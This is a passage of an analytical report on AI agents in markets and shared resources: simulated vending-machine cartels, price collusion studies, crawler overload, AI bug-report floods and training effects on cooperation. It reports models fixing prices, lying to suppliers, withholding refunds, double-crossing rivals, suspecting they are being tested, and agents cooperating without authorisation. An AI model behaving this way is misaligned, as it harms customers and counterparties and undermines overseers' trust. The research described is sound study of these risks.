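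Unequal agents could make society more or less equal, depending on who has the better ones. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) expect companies to sell the strongest agents at premium prices, and note that large firms can also run many more of them. But they point out that cheap agents could help people who cannot afford a lawyer or have no time to compare prices. Even a mediocre agent may help a shopper who has never haggled.

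In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) mention two remedies others have proposed. One is to give everyone access to a baseline agent. The other is to issue agents with credentials, so that people can have theirs deal only with agents of similar ability. Pattison and colleagues do not expect either to solve the problem easily.

A baseline agent would prevent the worst results. In the supply contracts, 36% of the deals between copies of GPT-4o-mini lost money for one side, but such deals had almost disappeared among middle-tier models. A baseline agent might also do nearly as well as the best agents in some negotiations. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, upgrading the buyer from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share by less than 3 percentage points. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, however, the same upgrade raised it by about 10 points,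 so people who could pay for the stronger model would still have an advantage. The baseline would also have to improve as premium agents did.

Sharp and colleagues discuss providing a public agent and subsidizing private ones, and warn that relying on a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition. They also consider capping the power of private agents, which would narrow the gap between stronger and weaker agents but might hold back useful innovation.

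Matching agents by bargaining strength requires a reliable measure of it, and general capability is a poor one. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max would both count as flagships, but Gemini took 79% of the gain when it bought from Qwen. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer, a 30-billion-parameter model, got better prices than GPT-5.4. A company could train such an agent and present it as a small, ordinary one. Any credential would need to be based on tests of the agent negotiating as both buyer and seller against several opponents, and it would lapse whenever the owner retrained the agent or changed its prompt.

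Even accurate matching rules out some trades that would benefit both sides. If the bicycle's only seller has a strong agent, a buyer with a weak agent might gain $3 instead of $10, but under strict matching the buyer would gain nothing. Matching also fits poorly with ordinary shopping, where one retailer serves customers with every kind of agent. The retailer could use a weaker agent for customers with weaker agents, but it would have little reason to do so unless a regulator required it.

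Liang and Xu recommend a simpler safeguard, a program that checks every proposed contract and blocks any that would lose the principal money. It requires no agreement with the other side and would work even for weak agents. In the bicycle example, it would stop the buyer's agent from paying $65 but would still allow $59.

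## Price agreements and broken promises in simulated markets

A buyer's agent can bargain a price down only while sellers compete. If the sellers' agents agree to charge more, a buyer's agent that walks away from one seller finds the same price at the next. Cooperation between sellers comes at their customers' expense, as with the petrol stations in the section on theory.

### How to tell collusion from a high price

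Suppose two drinks machines stand side by side, and each bottle costs its owner $1. Some customers compare prices and others use the nearer machine, so that each machine's daily sales are

14 − 4 × its own price + 2 × the other machine's price.

If each owner chooses between $3 and $4, their daily profits in dollars are as follows, with the row owner's first:

| | Other charges $4 | Other charges $3 |
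|---|---|---|
| Charge $4 | 18, 18 | 12, 20 |
| Charge $3 | 20, 12 | 16, 16 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging $4. If both owners charge $4, together they earn $4 a day more than if both charge $3. Their customers lose $14 a day, because they pay $12 more for the 12 bottles they still buy and lose $2 in benefit from the four they no longer buy.

An inspector who finds both machines charging $4 can't tell from the price alone whether the owners are colluding. Competing owners would already charge $3 here, three times the cost. In a hot week, when the 14 in the formula rises to 20, they would charge $4, because that is each owner's best price if the other charges $4. The owners might also have failed to notice that either of them could make more profit by lowering their own price.

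Economists therefore define collusion as sellers keeping prices high because each expects a price cut to provoke a response that costs it more than the cut would earn. An experimenter can test for this by forcing one machine's price down to $3 for a while and then returning it to $4. In the hot week, a competing owner would lower its price to $3.75 during the cut and go back to $4 afterwards. A colluding owner would drop to $3 and stay there for some time after the first machine returned to $4, making the undercutting unprofitable. An owner that had never considered the other machine would leave its price unchanged.

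The threat works only if the owners care enough about future profit. In the ordinary week, undercutting earns an extra $2 on the first day and loses $2 on every later day if the other owner never forgives it. Colluding is worthwhile for an owner who values tomorrow's profit at least half as much as today's. If the other owner notices a cut only half the time, that threshold rises to two thirds. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves both conditions in general form.

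Messages between sellers can be evidence of an agreement to fix prices. In most countries, such an agreement between competitors is illegal even if nobody keeps it, but customers lose money only if the sellers keep it.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulated market in which sellers can send such messages. In the solo version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and answers complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money. Andon Labs instructs each model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance.

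In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the Arena. According to the fan site Claude World, it got all three rivals to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 also formed cartels, gave suppliers false price quotes and failed to pay refunds.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception of this kind and less price-fixing from the next model in the series. Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7, but for reasons other than honesty. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, accepted supplier prices about twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer, quoted real prices to suppliers and still earned more than Opus 4.7.

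Opus 4.8 also set a high price without colluding, when it priced a Coke well above its rivals' and refused to lower the price after sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". It did collude in other cases. In one run it considered whether the simulation's rules forbade coordinating prices, decided that they did not, accepted an agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened sellers who left an agreed price, telling one that it and its partner had "far deeper reserves" for a price war. These threats come closest to the economists' definition of collusion, because the agent was trying to keep a price high through fear of retaliation.

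Claude Fable 5, tested in June, proposed price-fixing again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it was the only model to initiate collusion across five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, while GPT-5.5, which had joined some cartels in an earlier round, never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This difference is only suggestive, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten.

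In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided acts that were easy to detect more than acts that were harmful. Another possible reason is that textbooks and news reports describe insurance fraud as a crime far more consistently than they do an offer to stop undercutting a competitor.

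In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Some press reports, including TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and one in Vending Times, give $11,182 as Opus 5's result against these rivals, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as Opus 5's average in the solo test.

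Across the July games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. These figures do not show which model was least likely to keep an agreement, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Opus 5 made many agreements. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

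By September, the cartels had disappeared. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and neither GPT-6 Sol nor xAI's Grok 4.7 colluded. All three still lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged prices about 21% lower than it had really paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, although earlier GPT models had earned high scores without such conduct.

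The table follows Anthropic's models through four rounds of the Arena:

| Model | Price-fixing | Finished behind |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Some, less than earlier models | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 |
| Fable 5 (June) | Started every cartel | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 (July) | In all six games | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | None | GPT-6 Sol |

Price-fixing rose and fell within five months, which does not look like a steady effect of capability. It also did not reliably lead to winning, since Fable 5 started every cartel in its round and finished last. A seller outside a cartel can profit greatly from it, as the $20 in the drinks example shows, and this may have helped GPT-5.5.

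Each round has only a few games, and the models often suspected that their customers were not real. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which took the solo test in the autumn, remembered details from the benchmark's paper and suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt. An agent with such suspicions may fix prices because it thinks nobody will suffer, or refuse because it thinks someone is grading it. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals are encouraging, but they do not show what it would do in a real shop.

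### A floor of $2.15

In one episode from July, all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out within days at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so undercutting competitors by one cent can nearly triple a machine's profit. If three machines charge $2.15 and split 30 sales a day equally, each makes a profit of $6.50. If one of them cuts its price to $2.14 and takes all 30 sales, it makes $19.20.

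A Ukrainian account, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), describes what happened next. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. It sent Sol an angry email accusing it of manipulation, but added that it would not report Sol to the simulation's management because Sol's conduct was competitive and not fraudulent. Opus then lowered its own price to $2.14. Sol complained to management that Opus had broken the agreement and demanded a fine or disqualification. Management answered every report with the same automatic message and never intervened.

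Opus's cut to $2.14 is what any competing seller would do to win its customers back. A seller enforcing a cartel would have gone lower, or kept its price down after Sol returned to $2.15. The emails show that the models made an agreement, but it lasted barely longer than the email exchange itself, so there was little for retaliation to sustain.

The betrayal also did little for customers, who saved one cent on a bottle that still sold for 64 cents above cost. Competition brings the price down only if the sellers keep undercutting each other, and two sellers both charging $2.14 may decide to stop.

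The way Andon Labs set the goal may have encouraged the double-crossing. TechRepublic describes each model's mission as making more money than the others, whereas Andon Labs' posts describe it as maximising the model's balance. An agent trying only to outrank its rivals gains nothing from an agreement that enriches everyone equally, unless it breaks the agreement while they keep it. It may prefer to keep the agreement if its goal is a higher balance and it expects to meet the same rivals every day.

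Sol was not always bad for customers. It paid them $655 in refunds over the six games, compared with $8.54 from Opus 5, and still won. A company would have had to check both Sol's refunds and its emails to see that a seller that seemed fair to customers was also organising cartels and could not be trusted by the other members.

### Higher prices without any messages

Sellers can keep prices high without email. Keppo and colleagues had language models sell the same product for up to 1,000 rounds, with no way to communicate except through their prices. Each agent knew that a unit cost it $1, but not the formula that determined demand. It saw its own sales and profits and, in most conditions, its rival's past prices. With two sellers, the competitive price was about $1.47, and the price that maximized joint profit was about $1.92.

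Most of the sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The researchers set each agent's patience through its prompt. A patient agent valued the next round's profit at 95% of the current round's, and a short-sighted one counted only the current round. They ran each condition ten times:

| Sellers | Average price | Compared with $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
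| Two patient | $1.80 | +22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | +10% |
| Two patient, one without the rival's past prices | $1.58 | +7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | $1.78 | +21% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | +36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | +11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | +3% |

The researchers measured whether prices settled close together and how high they were. They did not apply the most direct test of collusion, which is to force one seller to undercut and watch the response. But the short-sighted pairs, which ran on the same model in the same market, are a useful control. They charged the competitive price, so the patient sellers' higher price cannot be a simple failure to work out what to charge. The higher price depended on the sellers valuing the future, as the theory of collusion predicts.

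Hiding past prices from one seller also had the predicted effect. In a typical run, that seller held its price at $1.60 while the other settled at $1.55. The first seller had no way to see the other's cut and so could not retaliate.

Pairing models of different sizes hardly changed the final price, but it more than doubled the number of rounds sellers took to reach it, from 195 to 458. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the 32-billion-parameter model kept its price fairly steady while a 14-billion-parameter version experimented and then followed. The larger model settled about five cents below the smaller one, which gave it more of the sales without setting off a round of price cuts. The presence of a weaker agent therefore does not guarantee that a market will avoid collusion. However, the study did not test two of the smaller models together, so it cannot show whether capability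 itself makes collusion more likely.

The study's figures understate collusion in larger groups because they compare every group with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price normally falls as the number of sellers rises. The study's demand formula gives about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five, and the average prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above these levels. The three sellers' $2.00 is the price that would maximise their joint profit, although they may have chosen it partly because it is a round number. Five sellers never settled on a common price, as the researchers report, but their customers still paid more than the competitive price.

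A few runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced more extreme results. Two patient sellers charged $2.31 on average, 57% above the competitive price. Part of this price must be a mistake, because they would have earned the most at $1.92. The high price hurt customers badly, and by the same demand formula, the sellers sold about 60% less than competing sellers would have and earned only about 7% more.

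The researchers then told the GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The patient pair's price dropped from $2.31 to $1.04, just above cost. At that price a seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so the agents had done far more than stop colluding. A sentence in a prompt can therefore have a large effect, but few companies would keep an instruction that cost them most of their profit, and regulators would struggle to check whether it was there. It might be more useful to instruct the agent to choose its best price given what its rivals charge now, without trying to influence what they charge later. Keppo and colleagues did not test an instruction like this.

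### Fear of price wars

The patient agents often justified their prices by saying they wanted to avoid a price war. In the run that paired a larger model with a smaller one, the larger model mentioned this 97 times in fewer than 345 rounds. Models in the Arena expressed the same worry. Fable 5 considered an agreement because "penny wars" were squeezing it and a rival, and Opus 4.8 warned another seller of a "race to the bottom".

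For customers, a price war is often just competition. An agent that has learned from business writing to see price wars as disasters may keep its prices high without any plan to punish a rival. Customers in a market of such agents would then pay high prices even if no agent proposed a cartel.

However, the agents' explanations are weak evidence of collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that five sellers who never settled on a price talked about price wars, as did a patient seller whose short-sighted rival held prices down. Searching agents' notes for "price war" would therefore turn up markets with very different prices. Watching how an agent responds to a rival's price cut would reveal more.

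### Which promises an economy of agents needs

Unreliable promises make ordinary trade more expensive. Suppose a vending agent places a special order with a bottler. The bottler gains $10 if the agent pays and loses $30 if the agent backs out after the bottles are printed. The order is worth accepting only if the risk of a broken promise is below 25%. At a higher risk, the bottler refuses or asks for a deposit, which a business with $500 in the bank may not be able to spare. Honest agents face the same refusals and deposits if the bottler cannot tell them apart from agents that might back out.

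When sellers promise each other to keep prices high, customers are harmed if the promise is kept. In the drinks example, two sellers' agents that never broke their word to each other would cost customers $14 a day, and the customers might never learn why. Making agents more trustworthy in general could therefore help the bottler and hurt the people who buy the bottles.

Some ways of making promises reliable avoid this problem better than others. Courts would enforce the bottler's contract but not a price-fixing agreement, so better contract enforcement helps trade without helping cartels. A public record of which agents keep their word could help both, since a seller forming a cartel could use it to avoid anyone who had undercut before. Companies could also keep their agents' messages to competitors for regulators to inspect. This would have exposed Sol's proposal, but it would not catch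 sellers who coordinate through prices alone.

Restricting information about rivals looks promising against those sellers, since it reduced the price rise among patient sellers from 22% to 7%. But prices are hard to restrict, because customers need to see them to compare them, and a seller's agent can read whatever a customer can. Restrictions make more sense for data that customers never see. Keppo and colleagues point to the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents. The settlement targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information.

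## What deployed agents have shown so far

The agents in these simulated markets emailed each other freely. Deployed agents rarely do this with agents that work for someone else. They mostly interact indirectly, by using the same website or sending work to the same people.

### Where agents meet

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, draws on conversations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. It reports that as of mid-2026, few organisations had deliberately connected agents, even their own. Coding was the main exception, because some coding tools have a lead agent that splits up a job and starts other agents to do the parts in parallel. Some customer-service systems pass a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent is active at a time and it receives the full context.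 That arrangement gives agents little opportunity to withhold information the way o3 did in Yadav and colleagues' task.

Agents with different owners were only beginning to interact. Consumers had started using their own agents to contact companies' customer service, where the company's agent usually follows a handbook and has little freedom to bargain. Project Deal, in which agents traded real belongings, was an experiment among colleagues. The framework's account is based on interviews, so it gives no percentages.

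Agents meet far more often through shared resources. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, counted 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) drafted by agents in September 2026, over 40% of the total and up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). The true share may be higher, because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. Pull requests without a detected agent also rose, from roughly 90 million to around 150 million a month on these figures, so either people opened many more or many agents went uncounted. These agents work for many owners and have no need to address each other, but they use the same servers and often need the same reviewers.

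### Crawlers at code-hosting sites

Crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, have done some of the clearest damage. Willis and colleagues cite cases in which crawlers competing for AI training data took down small code-hosting sites. The crawlers' operators had not planned an attack, but the flood of requests had the same effect as one.

*Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) reports that the site where developers of the Linux operating system publish their code receives about 6 million requests a day for pages showing individual commits, or saved changes. Ryabitsev roughly estimates that only about 2% of the site's traffic is legitimate. Producing pages for crawlers occupies 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores around the clock, more than all legitimate use combined. The site still responds quickly most of the time.

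Most of this work is unnecessary. Linux has about 1.48 million commits, and anyone can copy them all with a standard command. But the site hosts 922 variants of the code, which mostly repeat the same commits at different addresses, making about 1.4 billion pages. About 2 million requests a day get past the site's defences. At that rate, crawlers could fetch every distinct commit in less than a day, but fetching all the duplicates would take nearly two years.

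The operators first blocked crawlers that identified themselves, and the crawlers began posing as ordinary browsers. Next, the operators blocked individual addresses and then whole networks, which occasionally shut out legitimate users. The crawlers moved to millions of home and mobile connections. They used each address for four or five requests and never again, so blocking it achieved nothing.

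The operators then made every visitor's device solve a puzzle before loading a page. The device must find a string that, combined with its own address and a secret from the site, produces a code beginning with four zeros. It can only do this by trial and error, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average. This hardly matters to someone reading a few pages, but the computation adds up for a crawler requesting millions. The crawlers stopped for a few months and then started solving the puzzles. Requiring a fifth zero, which takes 16 times as many attempts, made phones warm and delayed their users by a few seconds, but it kept most crawlers out for only a few more months. A third of the requests now arrive with the puzzle solved. The operators are therefore switching off features that generate many addresses and restricting resource-intensive ones for anonymous visitors.

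Ryabitsev mostly blames the site's outages on badly designed systems for testing software, rather than on crawlers. These systems may have 20 machines request a partial copy of the code at once.

GitHub has come under similar strain from agents doing ordinary work for their users. Its commits doubled in four months, and a traffic peak caused "capacity failures" and an outage (Campbell, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, August 2026). GitHub added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year (Tom's Hardware, *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*). A small site that can't afford to expand like this has to turn visitors away.

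### Accurate bug reports and too few people

Open-source software projects are often limited most by the time of their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes two waves of AI-written reports about security flaws. Many in the first wave were worthless, including one about a crash that had never happened in a function that did not exist. The project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws on 1 February 2026. Reports later returned in large numbers, but these were good. In October, Stenberg called them "typically accurate and correct", though too wordy, in *ignore the slop* (2026).

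The improvement in reports did not reduce the work. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and better ones take longer. AI tools are very good at finding bugs but are often wrong about which ones are security risks, so a person still has to decide. Few reports include a fix. Several people may also run the same tool and report the same flaw, much as crawlers fetch the same commit from hundreds of addresses. Stenberg argues that the project cannot ignore the reports, because the flaws are real and would leave its users exposed.

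Linux has a similar problem on a larger scale. It is approaching 2,000 recorded vulnerabilities per release, and its maintainers say they are "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Poor contributions also persist in some places. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that a Linux Foundation survey found large projects suffered most from them. Maintainers of those projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

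GitHub and Microsoft have tried checking findings before maintainers see them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects, or about 16 per project. If each report takes half a day to assess, one maintainer still needs eight working days to get through 16. But most of the checking falls on whoever runs the tool, which gives them a reason to avoid producing bad findings.

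### Overload without selfishness

Suppose ten researchers each send one report a week to a maintainer who can assess ten, so everyone gets an answer. If AI tools let each researcher find five flaws a week, 50 reports arrive and the backlog grows by 40 every week. The researchers have not become more selfish, and they still report each real flaw they find, as the project wants. Slow searching had kept the number of reports within what the maintainer could assess.

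A maintainer's working hours return every week no matter how many of them others used the week before, unlike the stock in the renewable-resource model. But the backlog carries over, and an exhausted volunteer may leave for good.

The crawlers' operators look more selfish, since they disguise the crawlers and route them through other people's home connections. This is evidence about the operators because a typical crawler is a simple program that follows links, without a language model to weigh its own gain against the site's loss. Much of the traffic doesn't even serve the operators' interests, because they could get the same code sooner by copying the collection once.

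Neither case compares stronger and weaker models under the same instructions, so neither tests the capability–cooperation tradeoff. Still, a more capable crawler might reduce the load by noticing the simple copying command and no longer fetching duplicates, but better bug-finding tools have given maintainers more work because the tools' reports are now too accurate to dismiss. An agent can therefore strain a shared resource more as it improves, even if it is just as willing to cooperate.

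### Unauthorised cooperation

According to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), many OpenAI agents cooperated without authorisation in a 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, some to the detriment of their own tasks.

This incident is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that stronger agents do not cooperate, because o1 seldom gave up its own success for the group in the public goods game. A single incident cannot establish how common such behaviour is, and there was no comparison with weaker agents, so cooperation could still decline on average as models improve. Even so, safeguards should not depend on capable agents acting alone.

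i24NEWS quotes three tentative explanations from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Developers train models to be agreeable, so agents may give in to each other's requests. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of solidarity and sacrifice. And some training rewards a group of agents for reaching a shared goal. If any of these is right, the agents' cooperation came from how developers trained them and need not fade as they become more capable.

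The agents were also cooperating against the wishes of the people responsible for them, so their behavior was closer to collusion than to contributing to a public good. A developer who responded to the 2025 experiments by training agents to help one another whenever possible could make such incidents more likely.

### Rules for access, payment and identity

Agents with different owners need ways to use each other's services, pay each other and identify themselves. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) lists protocols for all three. In 2024, Anthropic published one for connecting models to tools. In 2025, Coinbase published one for payments, and developers of the Ethereum blockchain proposed one for identity. None of these protocols determines who gets a scarce resource.

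The law on access is also unsettled. Website operators can publish a file to ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. Pattison and colleagues explain that American platforms have almost unlimited discretion to block agents, including those acting for a customer. The standard emerging in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity would require an agent to have permission from both its user and the platform. In 2000, a court stopped a crawler that generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Crawlers account for a far larger share of traffic at the Linux site, but its operators would have to find out who is responsible before they could sue.

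Pattison and colleagues propose that people should generally be able to send an agent wherever they may go themselves. Agents would declare their identity and purpose, and platforms would restrict them only to prevent concrete harm, using the mildest means that work. These rules would distinguish a shopper's assistant from an anonymous crawler, but they would not settle how much each legitimate assistant may use a shared service. In an example from Willis and colleagues, many assistants share a service that slows down when requests exceed a limit. Even if every owner has permission to use it, they all wait longer when all their assistants use it heavily.

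The usual rule, first come, first served, favours the fastest agent. Aldridge describes how trading firms spent heavily to reach stock exchanges microseconds before their rivals, although all of them would have been better off if none had. One remedy is to collect orders over a short interval and process them together, so that arriving slightly earlier brings no advantage. A popular restaurant could similarly collect requests for an hour and then draw lots, although everyone would wait longer for an answer. The restaurant would also need a reliable way to tell which agents belong to the same person, since someone could otherwise improve their odds by sending a hundred. Identity protocols could help with that.

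Sites could also charge for access. Crawlers already solved a puzzle to get into the Linux site, but the computation benefited nobody. A small payment could at least fund more servers, although the site would then have to decide whether human readers should pay too.

Aldridge has also developed a matching method in which each agent reports a few weights, such as how much it cares about price or delivery time, instead of ranking every option. Its guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and the evidence for agent shopping comes from a simulation. The survey also cites support for the idea that rules can account for much of how well a market performs. In a 1993 experiment, Gode and Sunder had computer traders bid at random but banned loss-making trades. The market still achieved nearly as much of the possible gain as one with human traders.

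### Who can impose the rules

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts deployments by who governs the agents. A single organisation may control them all, several organisations may accept common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A company can limit its own coding agents, and a marketplace can suspend a member whose agent misbehaves, but the operators of the Linux site control only their own servers.

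The framework covers four tasks that become harder as agents interact: tracing who caused an outcome, keeping agents within their authority, supervising them, and testing whether they are fit for use. Crawlers that discard an address after five requests defeat tracing. Supervision is harder because agents can act faster than people can review their actions, so the framework recommends shifting towards automatic limits. Many copies of one agent can share a flaw and fail together, which testing a single copy would miss.

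The framework's controls are options for organisations to weigh, not a tested set of requirements. It also does not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, which may spread faster than the dealings it covers because consumers can deploy an agent without asking a risk or compliance department.

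## Whether the pattern persists as training changes

Rules for access and payment constrain agents from outside, but developers can also change the agents themselves, and they revise their training methods with almost every release. If a particular training method caused the drop in cooperation, a different one could reverse it, but if capability itself caused the drop, cooperation should keep falling as models improve.

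### What each kind of training rewards

Developers first train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it on example answers. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model can learn only from behavior it tries, and in common versions it learns nothing from a task if all its attempts score the same.

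What training teaches a model about other agents depends on what it rewards. Solving a mathematics problem with a checkable answer involves no other agents, so training on such problems teaches nothing directly about cooperation. It may still affect cooperation indirectly, if the model comes to treat every situation as a problem whose correct answer is the highest score for itself.

In single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, training a player on its own score pushes it to defect. Training it on the sum of both players' scores pushes it to cooperate with any partner, even one that always defects.

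A developer can also write principles of conduct, have a model judge answers against them, and reinforce the answers that fit best. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) quotes the instruction in Anthropic's constitution for Claude to "maintain the core values and judgment that guide its interactions with humans" when it deals with other AI systems.

These rewards lead to different predictions:

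| Training rewards | With teammates | With strangers | With rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to single-player problems | No direct effect | Defects if it treats the game as a calculation | Competes hard if told to win |
| A shared team score | Helps freely | Helps, and can be exploited | Gives too much away |
| Its own profit | Helps when that pays | Takes what it can | Does whatever paid against its training rivals |
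| Following written principles | Helps within its instructions | Deals fairly | Competes honestly, if the principles hold under pressure |

### Single-player problems

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, compared versions of the same model saved after successive stages of training. They did this for seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of each version played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas. The table shows how often they contributed in a public goods game that returned half of each contribution to the contributor, as Li and Shirado's did:

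| Model family | After text prediction | After example answers | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 39% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 38% | 4% |
| InternLM2 | 35% | 33% | 41% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 15% | 45% | 32% |
| Tülu-3 | 99% | 36% | 30% |
| Zephyr | 49% | 52% | 90% |
| Average | 57% | 35% | 36% |

The average fell by 22 points after training on examples and then hardly changed, so most of the drop came before any reinforcement learning. The last training stage had opposite effects in different model families.

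DeepSeekMath offers the clearest evidence that single-player training can reduce cooperation, because its contributions fell from 38% to 4% in its last stage, which was reinforcement learning on mathematics. Nemotron-Cascade, however, changed little after a similar stage. Its average cooperation across five games went from 53.1% to 54.2% after reinforcement learning on mathematics, then to 53.4% after further training on programming. An earlier stage, which rewarded the model for following explicit instructions, had raised cooperation from 38.6% to 53.1%. Training on problems with checkable answers does not always make a model less cooperative, and other training can restore cooperation that an earlier stage removed.

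Before fine-tuning, three model families contributed at least 98% of the time regardless of how much a contribution returned, which suggests that they were not taking the payoffs into account. Part of the later drop may have occurred because the models had begun to understand the game. In the traveller's dilemma, however, where cooperating means naming a high price, the fine-tuned models cooperated more on average than the originals.

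### Training on one's own score or the group's

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested different scores directly in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In one of their games, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round a coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, and the players must exchange messages to find out who values the coins more. Each then claims some coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, each player receives a share proportional to their claim.

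If both players always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other. Since the roles vary, each averages 27.5 points. If the player who values the coins less always claims none, the other gets 100 points and each averages 50.

The researchers trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways. One kind of agent learned from its own score and another from the sum of both scores. A third learned through Advantage Alignment, a method that teaches reciprocity. Their average points per round were as follows:

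| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed score, summed score | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed score, own score | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal, reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal, own score | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal, summed score | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training agents on their own score led to greedy play in all three of the study's games, with Llama and Gemma models as well as Qwen. Training them on the summed score made them excellent teammates, but greedy strangers could easily exploit them.

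Own-score agents were honest about their positions when they played copies of themselves, though they still claimed every coin. But when Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent against OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b, set to low reasoning effort, the Qwen agent sometimes lied about which player valued the coins more. The larger model acted on the lies and claimed fewer coins. An agent trained for its own gain may therefore learn to deceive if its training partners are easy to fool.

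### Learning that a partner learns

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) showed that agents trained only for their own score can come to cooperate if they take into account that their partners are learning too. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary learner adjusts after each batch of games as if its partner's behavior were fixed. A learning-aware agent sees a record of many games, including its partner's adjustments, and its training credits early moves for changing how the partner plays later.

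Learning-aware agents learned to extort ordinary learners, inducing them to cooperate while taking an unfair share of the points. When two extortionists met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated. They reached cooperation only if the training group also contained ordinary learners. In a group of only learning-aware agents, all kept defecting, because they could no longer watch a partner learn and discover how their own defections shaped its later play.

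Special training may be less necessary than this suggests. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning but varied the agents' partners. The agents played half their games against other learners and half against simple, randomly chosen strategies, and had to work out from the play which kind they faced. They learned to cooperate with one another. When the researchers revealed the partner's identity or strategy, or removed the random strategies, the agents ended up defecting.

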